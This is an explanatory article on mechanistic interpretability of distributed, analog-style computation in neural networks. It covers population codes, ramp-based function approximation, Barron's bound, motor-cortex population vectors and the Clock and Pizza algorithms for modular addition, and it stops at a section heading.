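# Interpreting computation that neural networks spread over many neurons to handle continuous quantities

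## What it means for a computation to have no meaningful single neuron

Developers choose a neural network's structure and training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does with an input. Mechanistic interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to work out what algorithm those weights carry out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes this work as reverse engineering, in which researchers split the network into components, form a hypothesis about what each one does, and test it.

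Interpreting a network depends on how it is split into components. Neurons are the obvious choice, and much early work in the field consisted of finding a neuron that responds to something a person can name, such as a dog's head. But an angle, a date or the number of characters so far on a line of text can change by small steps, and networks often handle such a value through small contributions from many neurons, so there may be no single neuron that holds the date. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability research company Goodfire, lists days of the week, months, years and character counts among the things for which researchers have found loops and smooth curves inside language models.

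### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. Each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back to it. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which contain the neurons, process each token separately.

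An MLP layer takes the vector x and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives one number per neuron. An activation function then acts on each of those numbers separately. The simplest one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. What comes out is the neuron's activation. A second matrix turns the activations into a new vector, and the layer adds that vector to x. Leaving out constants,

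y = x + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is a vector that training has fixed. Işık (2026), in *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*, a set of lecture slides, gives a tidy imaginary case: one neuron becomes active when the first name "Michael" and the surname "Jordan" are both present, and its output vector adds "plays basketball". Newer models use a more elaborate activation function, but a neuron still does what Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe: it adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream.

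Later layers receive only the sum. Nothing in the formula requires any one term to mean anything.

Only some of the numbers inside a network can be expected to have a meaning of their own. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider the vector that represents a word when it enters the network. One could apply any invertible linear transformation to that vector and undo it in the weights that follow. The model would behave identically, but the vector's coordinates would be different, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. The same argument does not apply to neurons, because the activation function acts on each one separately. Elhage and colleagues therefore call the neurons a privileged basis. Training may align meaningful properties with individual neurons, though nothing guarantees it.

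### What "analog" means here

In *Analog Computation and Representation*, a work of philosophy, Maley (2020) argues that analog and digital machines differ in how they represent numbers, although people often use the words to mean continuous and discrete. A digital machine represents a number by its digits. Twenty-nine in binary is 11101, so a digital circuit needs five voltages, four high and one low. An analog circuit represents twenty-nine by twenty-nine volts, and adds numbers by adding voltages. Some historical analog computers had parts that jumped between fixed values, but Maley still counts them as analog because six volts stood for six.

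A good example is the tide-predicting machine that William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, designed in the nineteenth century. Quanta Magazine's *What Is Analog Computing?* (2024) explains that mathematicians had described the tides with a complex trigonometric expression, and Thomson arranged cranks and pulleys so that turning them produced its value.

Neural networks run on digital chips that store every activation in binary, but "analog" describes how the network uses those values. An activation of 0.8, for example, pushes the result twice as far as one of 0.4. Here, analog computation means computation in which graded values represent a continuous quantity and the result is a sum of many graded contributions. The sum makes such computation hard to interpret, and requiring it makes this definition narrower than Maley's account. A single neuron whose activation rose with temperature would be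 analog in Maley's sense, but it would be easy to interpret because its activation would indicate the temperature.

### Features, and the tools that look for them

Researchers moved away from interpreting single neurons well before they worried much about continuous quantities, because many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known example, a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers instead began to look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, along directions in the space of activations. A direction is any weighted combination of neurons.

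Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature i has a direction Wᵢ, and when several features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the network's internal vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who had helped propose this formulation, conceded that it combined two separate claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional, and the second is that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Olah thought the second was much more important, and a feature can satisfy it even if its possible values form a curve or surface.

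In practice, feature-based tools rely on the assumptions that concepts are directions, that few of them are active at once, and that a person can name each one. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, separates a weak form of the hypothesis (many features are directions) from a strong form (all or nearly all are). It accepts the weak form as well supported and treats the strong form as speculation. It also points out that being able to name each feature is an extra assumption. For example, a network might run some internal procedure several times and keep a counter. The counter could be a direction and still correspond to nothing in the input or the output, so a person would have to understand the procedure to understand the counter.

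The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the tool that relies most heavily on these assumptions. It is a second network that reconstructs the original network's activations x from a large learned dictionary D. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) write its training goal in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* as minimising ‖x − zD‖² + λR(z), with z = ReLU(xW). The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second keeps most entries of z at zero, so that each input activates only a few dictionary features. Researchers then try to name each feature from the texts that activate it.

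A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that quantity. Sharkey and colleagues warn that this correlation does not establish that the network uses the information.

Ablation directly tests whether a network uses part of its activations. The experimenter removes or replaces that part and measures how the output changes. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes a version in which the experimenter keeps the most active neurons on each token, sets the rest to zero and checks how much worse the model's predictions become.

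An attribution graph maps a model's computation on a single prompt. Its nodes are the units active on that prompt, and its edges record how much each one influenced the next. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues have used these graphs to trace circuits in language models. The nodes can be dictionary features or MLP neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracing method that works directly on the neurons.

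### Superposition and population codes

Two quite different arrangements can leave a neuron looking meaningless, and it is easy to run them together because both are "distributed".

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, distinguishes two meanings of "distributed" with an example from neuroscience. Suppose a network must represent coloured shapes, with four colours and four shapes, using neurons that are either on or off. It could give each of the sixteen combinations its own neuron. It could instead use eight neurons, four for colour and four for shape, and turn on one of each, which Olah calls composition. Or it could use only four neurons and assign each combination its own arbitrary pattern, since four on/off neurons have sixteen possible patterns. This is the most extreme form of superposition, and an observer can learn almost nothing from a single neuron in it.

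Composition and superposition compete for the same activation patterns. A group of m on–off neurons has 2ᵐ patterns. If features can occur in any combination, each combination needs its own pattern, so there can be at most m features. If only one item ever occurs at a time, the network can store up to 2ᵐ items, but it needs a nonlinear step to retrieve them. Real networks can fall between these extremes when features are sparse, meaning rarely present. They then store more features than they have dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions, which causes a little interference when two features occur together.

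In the same sixteen-neuron code, a linear probe for "red" works perfectly because it can add up the four neurons for red shapes. Olah nevertheless thinks the network has no "red" feature. If he is right, a probe can succeed without finding a feature of the network.

Neurons that are only on or off don't illustrate continuous quantities, which require the idea of a population code, in which the joint activity of many neurons represents one quantity. For example, eight neurons can together represent an angle θ. Their preferred angles φᵢ are spaced 45 degrees apart around the circle, and each neuron's activation is aᵢ = ReLU(cos(θ − φᵢ)). The activation is highest when θ equals the preferred angle and falls to zero 90 degrees away. A plot of aᵢ against θ is the neuron's tuning curve, a term from neuroscience.

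At θ = 20° four neurons are active. Those that prefer 0°, 45°, 90° and 315° have activations of about 0.94, 0.91, 0.34 and 0.42. None of these numbers settles the angle. The neuron that prefers 0° has the same activation at 340° as at 20°. But let each neuron's output vector be (cos φᵢ, sin φᵢ), so that the layer computes

a₁(cos φ₁, sin φ₁) + … + a₈(cos φ₈, sin φ₈) = 2(cos θ, sin θ)

and the sum is an arrow that points exactly at 20°. The same holds for every other angle.

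Representing one angle with eight neurons differs from superposition, which packs many features into fewer dimensions and works because few of them are active at once. The angle needs several neurons active at every value. The most important difference for an interpreter is that overlap between unrelated features is noise, while the overlap between the neurons for 0° and 45°, which both respond to 20°, carries information about the angle. Anthropic's 2024 note makes the same observation about feature manifolds, the curves or surfaces along which a network lays out a continuous quantity. Neighbouring points on a manifold are nearly parallel, and this overlap is useful.

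The two arrangements can also occur together. Bhalla and colleagues model representations as sums of points from many curved surfaces, which together need more dimensions than the network has. When discrete features are in superposition, there is a definite list of them for an SAE to recover, but when the underlying structure is a circle, the number of features depends on how finely someone chooses to divide it.

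### Three cases

"No meaningful single neuron" could describe at least three situations, and they call for different evidence.

In the mildest case, a person can describe every neuron's tuning curve, and only the exact quantity requires the group. The standard example is the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues found in an image network, each of which responds to curves at one orientation. A label like "curve at about 45 degrees" is true and useful, so it would be wrong to call such a neuron meaningless. But when a curve's orientation falls between two neurons' preferred orientations, it can't be read from any single neuron.

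If there are eight hundred neurons instead of eight, evenly spaced around the circle, removing any one of them turns the arrow by less than a fifth of a degree. Turning all the preferred angles by the same arbitrary amount leaves the sum exactly as it was. The neurons are now interchangeable samples of one continuous family, and eight hundred correct labels add nothing to a single formula and the fact that the samples cover the circle evenly. Anthropic's note similarly describes a feature manifold as an infinite collection of one-dimensional features, none of them privileged. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that two SAE training runs can divide the same curve differently and both be right. A computation fits this case if no particular set of samples matters to the rest of the network, which is debatable with eight neurons.

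In the most severe case, the neurons have no short description. This goes beyond the neuron for cats and cars, which a list of three items describes well enough. One can construct such a case by giving each neuron random input weights on the angle and on fifty other quantities, then fitting only the output vectors. With enough neurons, the sum can come close to the correct arrow, although each neuron responds to an arbitrary mixture. Whether training produces such a computation is an empirical question, and failing to find a description does not show that none exists. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) counts neurons that resist precise description among the ways in which neurons could have failed as units of analysis. Both it and Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argue that neurons in current language models are far more readable than the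 field had assumed.

The absence of a meaningful unit is therefore a hypothesis to test separately for each computation. Even a complete set of labels would not settle whether the labels explain the computation or whether the explanation is a function that only the group computes. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* cites Borges's story of Funes, a man with a perfect memory who gives every number its own name and cannot see that this is the opposite of a number system. The list "0°, 45°, 90°" and so on describes the eight neurons accurately but omits the fact that makes them useful, which is that their weighted sum points at θ. For the Michael Jordan neuron, by contrast, the label and the connections are a complete explanation.

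## Theory: how a sum of simple neurons computes a smooth function

A group of neurons can compute a function that no single neuron in it computes, and the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. For example, a layer might receive a number x between −1 and 1 and should return x². Each neuron outputs ReLU(x − t), which stays at zero until x reaches the threshold t and then rises in a straight line. Ten of these ramps together can approximate x² to within 0.01.

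### Squaring and multiplying with ramps

A sum of ramps is a line that bends at each threshold, so the bends have to supply the curvature of x². The slope of x² is 2x, which increases at the constant rate 2. The layer therefore needs the same amount of bending everywhere, and on the interval from −1 to 1 this gives an exact formula:

x² = 1 − 2(x + 1) + 2 ∫ ReLU(x − t) dt, with t running from −1 to 1

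The first two terms give the parabola's tangent line at x = −1. The integral adds a ramp of infinitesimal slope at every threshold. Only thresholds below x contribute, so the integral equals (x + 1)²/2, and the right-hand side simplifies to x².

A real layer has finitely many neurons, which means replacing the integral with a sum. Dividing the interval into ten segments of width 0.2 and applying the trapezoid rule gives

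x² ≈ 1 − 1.8(x + 1) + 0.4 [ReLU(x + 0.8) + ReLU(x + 0.6) + … + ReLU(x − 0.8)]

The brackets contain nine ramps. A tenth neuron, ReLU(x + 1), supplies the straight line, because x + 1 is never negative here. The result joins eleven points on the parabola with straight segments. Between neighbouring points a and b, it exceeds the parabola by exactly (x − a)(b − x), which is largest halfway between them, at 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. At x = 0.5, for example, seven of the nine ramps are active and their activations add up to 4.9, so the layer returns 1 − 2.7 + 1.96 = 0.26 instead of 0.25. With n segments, the worst error is 1/n².

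Quadrature approximates an integral by a weighted sum of samples, and researchers have reported a version of it in networks trained on modular addition.

The same ramps can build any other smooth curve f if the output weights follow its second derivative f″(t) instead of the constant 2. For x³, the weight at threshold t is proportional to 6t. Since each neuron's output is a vector, one layer can write x² along one direction and x³ along another using the same ten neurons. Studying only what activates these neurons would reveal their ten thresholds but not that the layer computes x² and x³.

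The neurons can also be sigmoids, S-shaped functions that rise from 0 to 1, instead of ramps. *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function* (2025) approximates a function f with a weighted sum of equally steep sigmoids that rise at different places. Each output weight is the change in f from one grid point to the next. The sum is roughly a staircase that follows f, and the proof bounds two errors. Sigmoids aren't perfect steps, but making them steeper reduces that error. The staircase also departs from f between grid points, which a finer grid reduces.

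Multiplication follows from squaring through the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

If x and y lie between −1 and 1, so do u = (x + y)/2 and v = (x − y)/2, and the identity becomes xy = u² − v². Ten neurons can compute u², and another ten, with the signs of their output weights reversed, can compute −v². Each group of ten overestimates its square by 0 to 0.01, so the difference is off by at most 0.01. Together the twenty neurons multiply x and y, although each one computes only how far the sum or difference of the inputs has passed a threshold.

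### How the error shrinks with more neurons

A grid works well for one input but badly for many, because ten points per input means 10ᵈ points for d inputs. *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Barron, 1993) proved that a layer of neurons can avoid this exponential growth for a large class of functions.

Barron's condition concerns how much a function oscillates. Write f as a sum of waves, f(x) = ∫ exp(iω·x) f̂(ω) dω, where ω is a wave's frequency and |f̂(ω)| is its strength. Then average the frequencies, weighted by strength:

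C_f = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω

If C_f is finite, then for every n there is a layer fₙ of n sigmoidal neurons such that

∫ (f − fₙ)² dμ ≤ (2rC_f)²/n

Here μ is any probability distribution over inputs within distance r of the origin. The average squared error falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of neurons, and the exponent on n doesn't get worse as input dimensions are added. The activation function can be any bounded function that tends to 0 at −∞ and 1 at +∞. ReLU isn't bounded, but Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, points out that a difference of two shifted ReLUs is, so results of this kind carry over if two ReLUs replace each sigmoid.

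The neurons achieve this rate because their input weights can adapt to f. Barron also showed that if the n functions are fixed in advance and only their output weights can change, the worst squared error over the same class can't shrink faster than about (1/n)^(2/d). With twenty inputs, cutting that error to a tenth could take ten billion times as many fixed functions, while ten times as many neurons are enough under the earlier bound.

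The bound covers only the average squared error, so the layer can still be badly wrong on rare inputs. C_f can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, in which case the bound guarantees a small error only when n is very large. The bound shows that such a layer exists, but Barron knew of no algorithm that provably finds it in a reasonable time. The bound is also loose for a single input. The ramps for x² have an error of 1/n², so their squared error is 1/n⁴ rather than 1/n.

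For interpretability, the proof matters more than the rate. Suppose f is a weighted average of a possibly infinite family of functions, each of size at most b. Treat the weights as probabilities, draw n functions at random, and average them. The expected squared error is at most b²/n. At least one draw must have an error no larger than the expected error, so a layer that meets this bound exists. Barron credits this lemma to Maurey, and most of the rest of the proof shows that a function with finite C_f is such an average of sigmoids. *Sharp uniform approximation for spectral Barron functions by deep neural networks* (2025) still treats neurons as the samples in a Monte Carlo approximation.

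At least half of all random draws have a squared error within twice the expected value, because a nonnegative quantity can't exceed twice its average more than half the time. Two of these draws may have no neurons in common.

### The distribution of neurons as the object

Researchers who study very wide networks take the sampling idea literally. They write the output of a layer with m neurons as an average,

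f(x) = (1/m) Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

where σ is the activation function. As m grows, the average becomes an integral over a probability distribution of the parameters (a, w, b), and the distribution replaces the list of neurons as the thing to study. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes the first step as forgetting the order of the neurons. *Mean-Field Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) then treats each neuron as an independent draw from the distribution. As *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-layer ReLU-networks* (2020) puts it, the individual neurons are irrelevant to the function, and only their distribution matters.

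Gradient descent adjusts all the neurons at once, each according to its own parameters and the errors of the whole layer. The neurons therefore affect one another only through the function they jointly compute. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) compares them to particles that interact only through a shared field.

How far this applies to a language model is unclear. The theory mostly concerns networks with one hidden layer and the particular scaling 1/m. *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025) reports a result of Chizat and Bach that finite networks follow the infinite limit only over controlled stretches of training. Trained neurons also adjust to one another, and a coordinated set can need far fewer neurons than a random sample. If the thresholds for x² were random draws from −1 to 1, each with the same output weight,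 a typical error of 0.01 at x = 1 would take about 53,000 neurons, whereas ten neurons with evenly spaced thresholds are enough.

### The population vector and the effect of deleting a neuron

The earlier example of neurons that represent an angle shows what happens when an experimenter removes one term from a sum. The algebra is simplest without the ReLU, so let n evenly spaced neurons respond to the direction θ with cos(θ − θᵢ), where θᵢ is neuron i's preferred direction. A response can then be negative, which makes sense if it represents a change from a baseline. Neuron i's arrow is its response times (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ), and the first coordinate is

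cos(θ − θᵢ) cos θᵢ = ½ cos θ + ½ cos(θ − 2θᵢ)

When n is at least three, the last terms sum to zero around the circle. The second coordinate works out the same way, so the arrows add up to (n/2)(cos θ, sin θ). This sum, the population vector, points exactly in the direction θ and has length n/2.

If θ = 0 and we delete the neuron that prefers 45°, the sum loses that neuron's arrow, (0.5, 0.5), and becomes (n/2 − 0.5, −0.5). The estimate turns by the angle whose tangent is 1/(n − 1). That is about 8 degrees with eight neurons and about 0.6 degrees with a hundred, if they are placed so that one of them prefers 45°.

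Deleting the neuron that prefers 0° shortens the sum but doesn't turn it, because that neuron's arrow points in the same direction as the sum. An experimenter who deleted this neuron because it was the most active in the group would wrongly conclude that it plays no part in estimating the direction.

A small effect from deleting one neuron can therefore mean either that the network doesn't use the neuron or that the neuron is one of many equal contributors. Deleting a group of neurons can distinguish these cases, but the choice of group matters. In any large population, removing all the neurons that prefer directions between 0° and 90° turns the estimated direction by about 12°, while removing the same number spread evenly around the circle leaves it unchanged.

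The other seven responses still determine θ exactly after the deletion. The 8-degree error arises because the old output weights were set for eight neurons, and new weights would recover the angle. A probe trained on the seven responses would therefore succeed even though the network's own readout fails.

In the neuroscience study *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986) recorded from single neurons in motor cortex while trained monkeys reached from a central button to one of eight others. Of 282 neurons, 224 had firing rates that fitted a baseline plus a cosine of the angle between the movement and the neuron's preferred direction. The researchers multiplied each neuron's preferred direction by its change in firing rate and added the results. Across the eight movements, the sum differed from the true direction by 15.8 degrees on average.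 With twelve randomly chosen neurons, the average error was 29.7 degrees.

Going from 12 to 224 neurons cut the error by less than half, though it should have fallen by a factor of about four if random variation between neurons were the only source of error. Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets*, give a likely reason. They proved that the population vector is exact if tuning is symmetric around each preferred direction, the preferred directions cover space uniformly, and the strength of tuning is unrelated to preferred direction. Real neurons meet these conditions only approximately. The choice of weights also mattered. With 475 neurons, dividing each neuron's contribution by the depth of its tuning reduced the average error from 14.6 to 9.8 degrees.

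This evidence also doesn't show that the brain itself adds up the arrows, because the researchers recorded the neurons at different times and did the addition afterwards. In a transformer's MLP layer, by contrast, the addition is part of the architecture.

### A general recipe for encoding and decoding

Adding arrows along preferred directions works when the directions are evenly spread. The neural engineering framework, which Chris Eliasmith and Charles Anderson set out in their 2003 book *Neural Engineering*, handles the general case. The University of Waterloo's *Principle 1* states its first step as a pair of equations. Leaving out the timing of nerve impulses, they are

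aᵢ = G[αᵢ (eᵢ·x) + Jᵢ] and x̂ = Σ aᵢ φᵢ

In the encoding, neuron i projects the quantity x onto a direction eᵢ, multiplies the result by a gain αᵢ, adds a bias Jᵢ and applies a nonlinear function G. The decoding estimates x as a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, with one decoding vector φᵢ per neuron. The ramps fit this form if G is ReLU and the bias sets the threshold. Nengo's *NEF summary*, an introduction to the framework for users of the Nengo simulator, includes example code that likewise spaces the neurons' thresholds evenly, from −0.9 to 0.9.

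Least squares gives the decoders φᵢ that minimise the average of |x − x̂|² over the range of x. Replacing x with a function f(x) in that expression gives a second set of decoders, with which the same neurons compute f. This works because the joint activity of the neurons traces a curve in activation space as x varies, and a weighted sum of the activities along that curve can be a nonlinear function of x.

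A case with two neurons shows how much the decoders depend on the group. Let one neuron respond with cos θ and the other with cos(θ − 45°). Arrows along their preferred directions give the wrong answer: at θ = 90° the first neuron's response is zero, and the sum points at 45°. The correct decoders are (1, −1) for the first neuron and (0, √2) for the second, since

cos θ (1, −1) + cos(θ − 45°) (0, √2) = (cos θ, sin θ)

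The neuron that responds most strongly to 0° thus has an output vector that points at −45°. Anyone who interpreted the neuron from this vector alone would get its role wrong, because the vector makes sense only as a correction for the overlap with the other neuron. Adding a third neuron could change the vector again.

In a brain, the connection from neuron i to a neuron j in the next group combines i's decoder with j's encoder, as αⱼ(eⱼ·φᵢ). Many pairs of decoders and encoders have the same product, so according to the University of Waterloo's page, the decoder can't be read off the connection weights. A transformer stores output vectors and input weights separately, which makes the decoders easier to find. But an interpreter still has to work out what quantity x the neurons represent and along which directions.

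### Many sets of neurons, one function

The layer can still compute x² if the nine thresholds between −1 and 1 are unevenly spaced. Straight segments still join the points on the curve at those thresholds, and the worst error is a quarter of the square of the widest gap. Increasing the widest gap from 0.2 to 0.24, for example, raises the worst error only from 0.01 to 0.0144. When the thresholds move, only the output weights need adjusting. The right weight for a ramp between two others is the distance between its left and right neighbours' thresholds, so it depends on where the other neurons are.

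As the number of neurons grows, the target function leaves more of the details of individual neurons open. It determines only the total output weight per unit of threshold, which for x² must be 2 everywhere. Neurons with output weight 0.4 and thresholds 0.2 apart satisfy this, and so do neurons with output weight 0.04 and thresholds 0.02 apart.

*Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) studies the extreme case of networks with two layers of weights and no activation function. The important quantity is the second moment of the neurons, a matrix of the average products of their weights. Sets of neurons with different sizes and quite different distributions can have the same second moment. If they share it when training starts, they can share it at every later step.

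The cosine neurons are an example, because cos(θ − θᵢ) is a weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ. Two neurons that prefer 0° and 90° have the same second moment as a hundred spread evenly around the circle, and their arrows also add up to a vector along θ. The other 98 make the result less sensitive to the loss of a neuron but don't change the function. Similarly, in their 1988 study, Georgopoulos and colleagues found that 200 to 300 of the 475 neurons they recorded were enough for a good estimate of direction. This raised the possibility that many separate groups in motor cortex each carried the direction, but they had no evidence for or against it.

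Two networks could square numbers equally well with no threshold in common, so the search for a network's "right" units is ambiguous. Trying to match their neurons one to one would show differences that have no bearing on squaring. The thresholds in any one network are still definite. If it has ten segments, its output bends visibly at each threshold, so a careful plot would reveal them. But an explanation that applies to both networks has to describe something their neurons have in common, such as the range their thresholds cover and how output weight is distributed over that range.

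### Spread out does not mean meaningless

Individual neurons can be meaningful even when no single neuron holds the quantity, as the motor cortex data show. One neuron in the 1986 study had a baseline of about 17 impulses per second, and its rate rose and fell around that baseline by about the same amount, following the cosine of the angle between the movement and its preferred direction. The cosine accounted for 93% of the variation in its average rate across the eight movements, even though the neuron's firing rate alone can't identify the movement.

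Such neurons are common. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (Slatton, Chou and Chung, 2026) lists classic experiments that found neurons tuned to the orientation of an image, the animal's location and the direction of its head. In the motor cortex study, however, Georgopoulos and colleagues left 58 of their 282 neurons out of the population vector, 41 because their firing didn't vary significantly with direction and 17 because it varied in a way that the cosine didn't fit.

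*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) argues that a neuron's activity profile is often not enough to explain how a system computes. It recommends neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what function a system computes, what algorithm and representation it uses, and what physical parts carry them out. For the population vector, the function is to report θ, the algorithm is a weighted sum of arrows, and the parts are the particular neurons. A tuning curve describes only one of these parts, and in the two-neuron case, the tuning curve of the neuron that prefers 0° doesn't show that its arrow points at −45°.

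The theory doesn't guarantee readable tuning curves, however. Each neuron in Barron's construction approximates a step that switches on when the input passes a threshold along some direction ω. Barron's bound holds whether that direction follows a single position or mixes many unrelated quantities.

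## Experiments on small networks that learn modular addition

Adding modulo p means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p. On a clock, where p = 12, five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. In the usual experiment, p is a prime such as 59 or 113. The network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and produces a score for each possible answer c. Its prediction is the c with the highest score.

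The task became a standard test partly because it is small. With p = 113 there are only 12,769 pairs, so researchers can run a network on every input and compare an explanation with everything the network does. The task also produces grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022. A network first memorises its training pairs and fails on the others, then, after much more training, quite suddenly starts getting the others right. The inputs are arbitrary labels that don't indicate that 6 comes after 5, so the network has to work out the arithmetic from examples.

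### A transformer that adds with waves

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. They trained it on 30% of the possible input pairs for addition modulo p = 113.

The trained network places the numbers on circles. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/p. The number a then sits at the angle wa, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Such a pair is a Fourier feature. Adding b means rotating by a further wb, and since p steps make a whole number of turns, the circle takes care of the remainder. The coordinates of the sum come from identities such as

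cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Each circle adds a multiple of cos(w(a + b − c)) to the score of c. The cosine is largest when c is the right answer. This network used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activation. The 44 neurons assigned to the frequency k = 14 affected the scores almost entirely through waves of that frequency. Five waves with fitted weights explained 95% of the variance in the scores.

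Ablations confirmed that the network uses these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores clearly raised the loss, which measures how little probability the network gives the right answers. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the 433 neurons with their formulas, the loss rose by only 3%. Removing the ten directions in neuron space that carry the sines and cosines of a + b raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

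The identity above involves multiplying cosines, but Nanda and colleagues didn't show how the ReLU neurons do this, so their explanation was missing a middle step.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can combine the two angles in different ways. They called the algorithm described above the Clock. It has to multiply a function of a by a function of b, and attention can help because it multiplies the content of one token by a weight that depends on other tokens. They then fixed the attention weights at a constant, so that the attention layer could only add contributions from a and b. The network still learned the task, with p = 59, but used a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

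The Pizza starts from the midpoint of the two points on the circle. Its first coordinate is

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

and the second is the same with a sine in the last factor. The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre at the angle w(a + b)/2, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The MLP layer doubles the angle, and the score becomes

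|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is a weakness because pairs with different sums can have the same midpoint. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10.

Zhong and colleagues also used the factor to tell the algorithms apart. When they kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula 75%. Accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. As they gradually turned the attention back on, the trained networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock.

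Many of their networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task passed their test for circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The test was strict because each of the four main directions in the embedding had to follow an almost pure wave, so a direction that mixed two frequencies would fail. Even so, the two algorithms were found in a selected group of networks.

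### How ReLU neurons double an angle

With constant attention, a neuron can receive the same function of a and of b. For a neuron with phase φ, the input is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

The first factor is the same for every neuron at this frequency. The second contains half the sum, but the scores need the whole sum. ReLU supplies the doubling, because cutting off the negative half of a wave adds new waves to it:

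ReLU(cos θ) = 1/π + ½ cos θ + (2/3π) cos 2θ − (2/15π) cos 4θ + …

The term in cos 2θ, the second harmonic, has the angle the network needs. A neuron without the cut-off would output only cos θ.

The output weights pick out this term. Let the neuron write cos(wc + 2φ) to the score of answer c, so that its output phase is twice its input phase. If there are neurons at every phase, their total is

∫ ReLU(2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (4/3) |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

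with φ running from −π to π. All the other harmonics average to zero against cos(wc + 2φ). The absolute value appears because a negative first factor merely activates the neurons half a turn away, and turning φ by half a turn leaves 2φ at the same angle. This is exactly the Pizza score.

A real network has finitely many neurons. Take a = b = 0, for which the integral gives (4/3) cos(wc), and use eight neurons with phases 45 degrees apart, each weighted by 2π/8. Only three are active:

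- phase 0°, with activation 2 and output wave cos(wc)
- phase 45°, with activation 1.414 and output wave −sin(wc)
- phase −45°, with activation 1.414 and output wave sin(wc)

The last two cancel, and the total is (2π/8) × 2 cos(wc) = 1.571 cos(wc). The correct amplitude is 1.333, so the eight neurons overshoot by 17.8%.

With sixteen neurons the weight is 2π/16, and two more pairs are active. The pair at ±22.5° has activation 1.848 and adds 2.613 cos(wc). The pair at ±67.5° has activation 0.765 and subtracts 1.082 cos(wc). The total is (2π/16) × 3.531 cos(wc) = 1.387 cos(wc), which is 4.0% too high.

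No other input gives a larger error relative to the amplitude. With eight samples, the second harmonic is indistinguishable from the 6th, 10th, 14th and so on. These contribute 3/35, 3/99, 3/195, … of the correct amplitude, which adds up to 17.8%. With sixteen samples, the first such harmonics are the 14th and 18th, and the total is 4.0%. Each further doubling of the number of samples cuts the error roughly fourfold.

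For other inputs, the wave's peak also shifts slightly, by at most about 3.2 degrees with eight neurons and 0.35 degrees with sixteen. With p = 113, neighbouring answers on the circle are 3.2 degrees apart, so a neighbour of the correct answer would sometimes score highest with eight neurons but not with sixteen.

### Why one circle is not enough

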